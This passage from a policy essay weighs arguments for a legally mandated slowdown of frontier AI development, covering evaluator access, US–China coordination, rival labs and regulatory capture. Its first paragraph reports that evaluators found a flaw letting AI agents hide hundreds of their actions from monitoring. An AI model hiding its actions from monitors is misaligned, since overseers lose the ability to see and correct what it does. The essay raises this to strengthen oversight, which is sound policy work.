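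Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property, according to thezvi. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times. An evaluator who relies on a company's logs could miss the activity that a slowdown is supposed to prevent.

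A law could improve on this by letting the regulator choose the evaluators, guaranteeing them access to training records, and protecting their right to report a violation without the company's approval. It could also require companies to announce within a day or two when a pause begins or ends, which would have prevented the 22-day gap in October.

Two governments that distrust each other might accept a limit on very large training runs, because inspectors could count advanced chips and check large data centres, which are both hard to hide. They would have much more trouble agreeing to limit research, because verifying that limit would mean letting a rival read their best ideas.

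### Rivals who continue

The most common objection is that others won't slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone, which is the race game from the section on inevitability. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A national law would solve this part of the problem by binding both Google and Anthropic.

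A slowdown by the United States alone would not bind Chinese companies. According to Amodei, American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of theirs. Suppose the lead is nine months and American companies halve their pace while Chinese ones continue as before. China catches up after 18 months, and by then American companies are nine months behind where they would otherwise have been. The United States can therefore gain only as much time as its lead, six to 12 months at best, without falling behind. Most of Amodei's range of one to two years depends on China slowing down too.

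China might move more slowly even without an agreement. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese laboratories back, and that they have kept up partly by exploiting loopholes in American export controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter controls and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. If Chinese companies depend on copying, slower American progress would also give them less to copy. Anthropic benefits commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, so legislators should seek independent evidence for these claims.

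After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. These arrangements would help each side find out about a dangerous incident, but they don't limit how fast either side develops AI. Amodei welcomed the incident hotline in his November essay while asking Washington to maintain export controls. China may be reluctant to accept limits on its AI from a government that is also trying to keep chips from it.

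Trump opposes a slowdown. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and the Associated Press reported days later that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example supports leaving the decision to each company, but one company's delay doesn't prevent a competitor that sees the same danger from releasing its model anyway.

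Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development, and promised to admit independent evaluators too.

### Delayed benefits and the influence of large companies

Slower AI could also mean later cures for diseases. Amodei, who supports pacing, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a year's delay means losing one year of AI's future benefits, and a catastrophe would mean losing 50, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. Amodei believes an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk but gives no figure, and nobody has measured the effect. Hospitals could still use existing models if frontier development slowed, so patients would lose only the benefits that require more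 advanced ones.

Sceptics doubt that slowing AI development would reduce any unusual danger. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says that AI writing more code shows the technology is helpful, and he sees no reason for alarm. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate weakens this objection, but doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

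Another worry is that the largest companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that rules designed for laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories keep new competitors out. He has a point about audits and paperwork, which take a larger share of a small company's budget. A waiting period, however, holds back whoever has the most advanced model, and smaller companies can use the time to catch up. Legislators can limit large companies' advantage by applying the expensive duties only to frontier models and funding the evaluators through a revenue-based levy.

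Governments might also waste the time a slowdown gives them. The EU's Omnibus gave companies 16 more months to prepare for the high-risk duties, but extra time alone doesn't train inspectors. Researchers could use a slowdown even if politicians did nothing. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* lists possible uses, such as better methods for seeing how models work internally, practice for independent auditors and stronger defences against biological attacks. A legislature that wants time for itself should set its own tasks in advance, for example hiring testers and measuring how well public offices work without AI.

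The most serious objection for human agency is that a pause chosen by companies gives the public no more control. OpenAI decided when its September pause began, what it covered and when it ended. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, criticises Amodei for not saying to whom he would explain what Anthropic learned. She quotes his admission about the company's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, argues that democratic processes should decide the pace, but cannot do so if the public and policymakers lack information.

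Letting an official decide doesn't fully solve the problem. Le Pogam complains that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI but none on controlling the regulators who could switch it off. A law can reduce the danger of unchecked regulators by having the legislature set the conditions for a slowdown, requiring the agency to publish its reasons, and allowing developers and the public to challenge its decisions in court. In Amodei's proposal, a qualified agency could extend the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If the agency also had to publish the evaluators' main findings by day 30, a legislative committee could question the developer before the new model began work on its successor.
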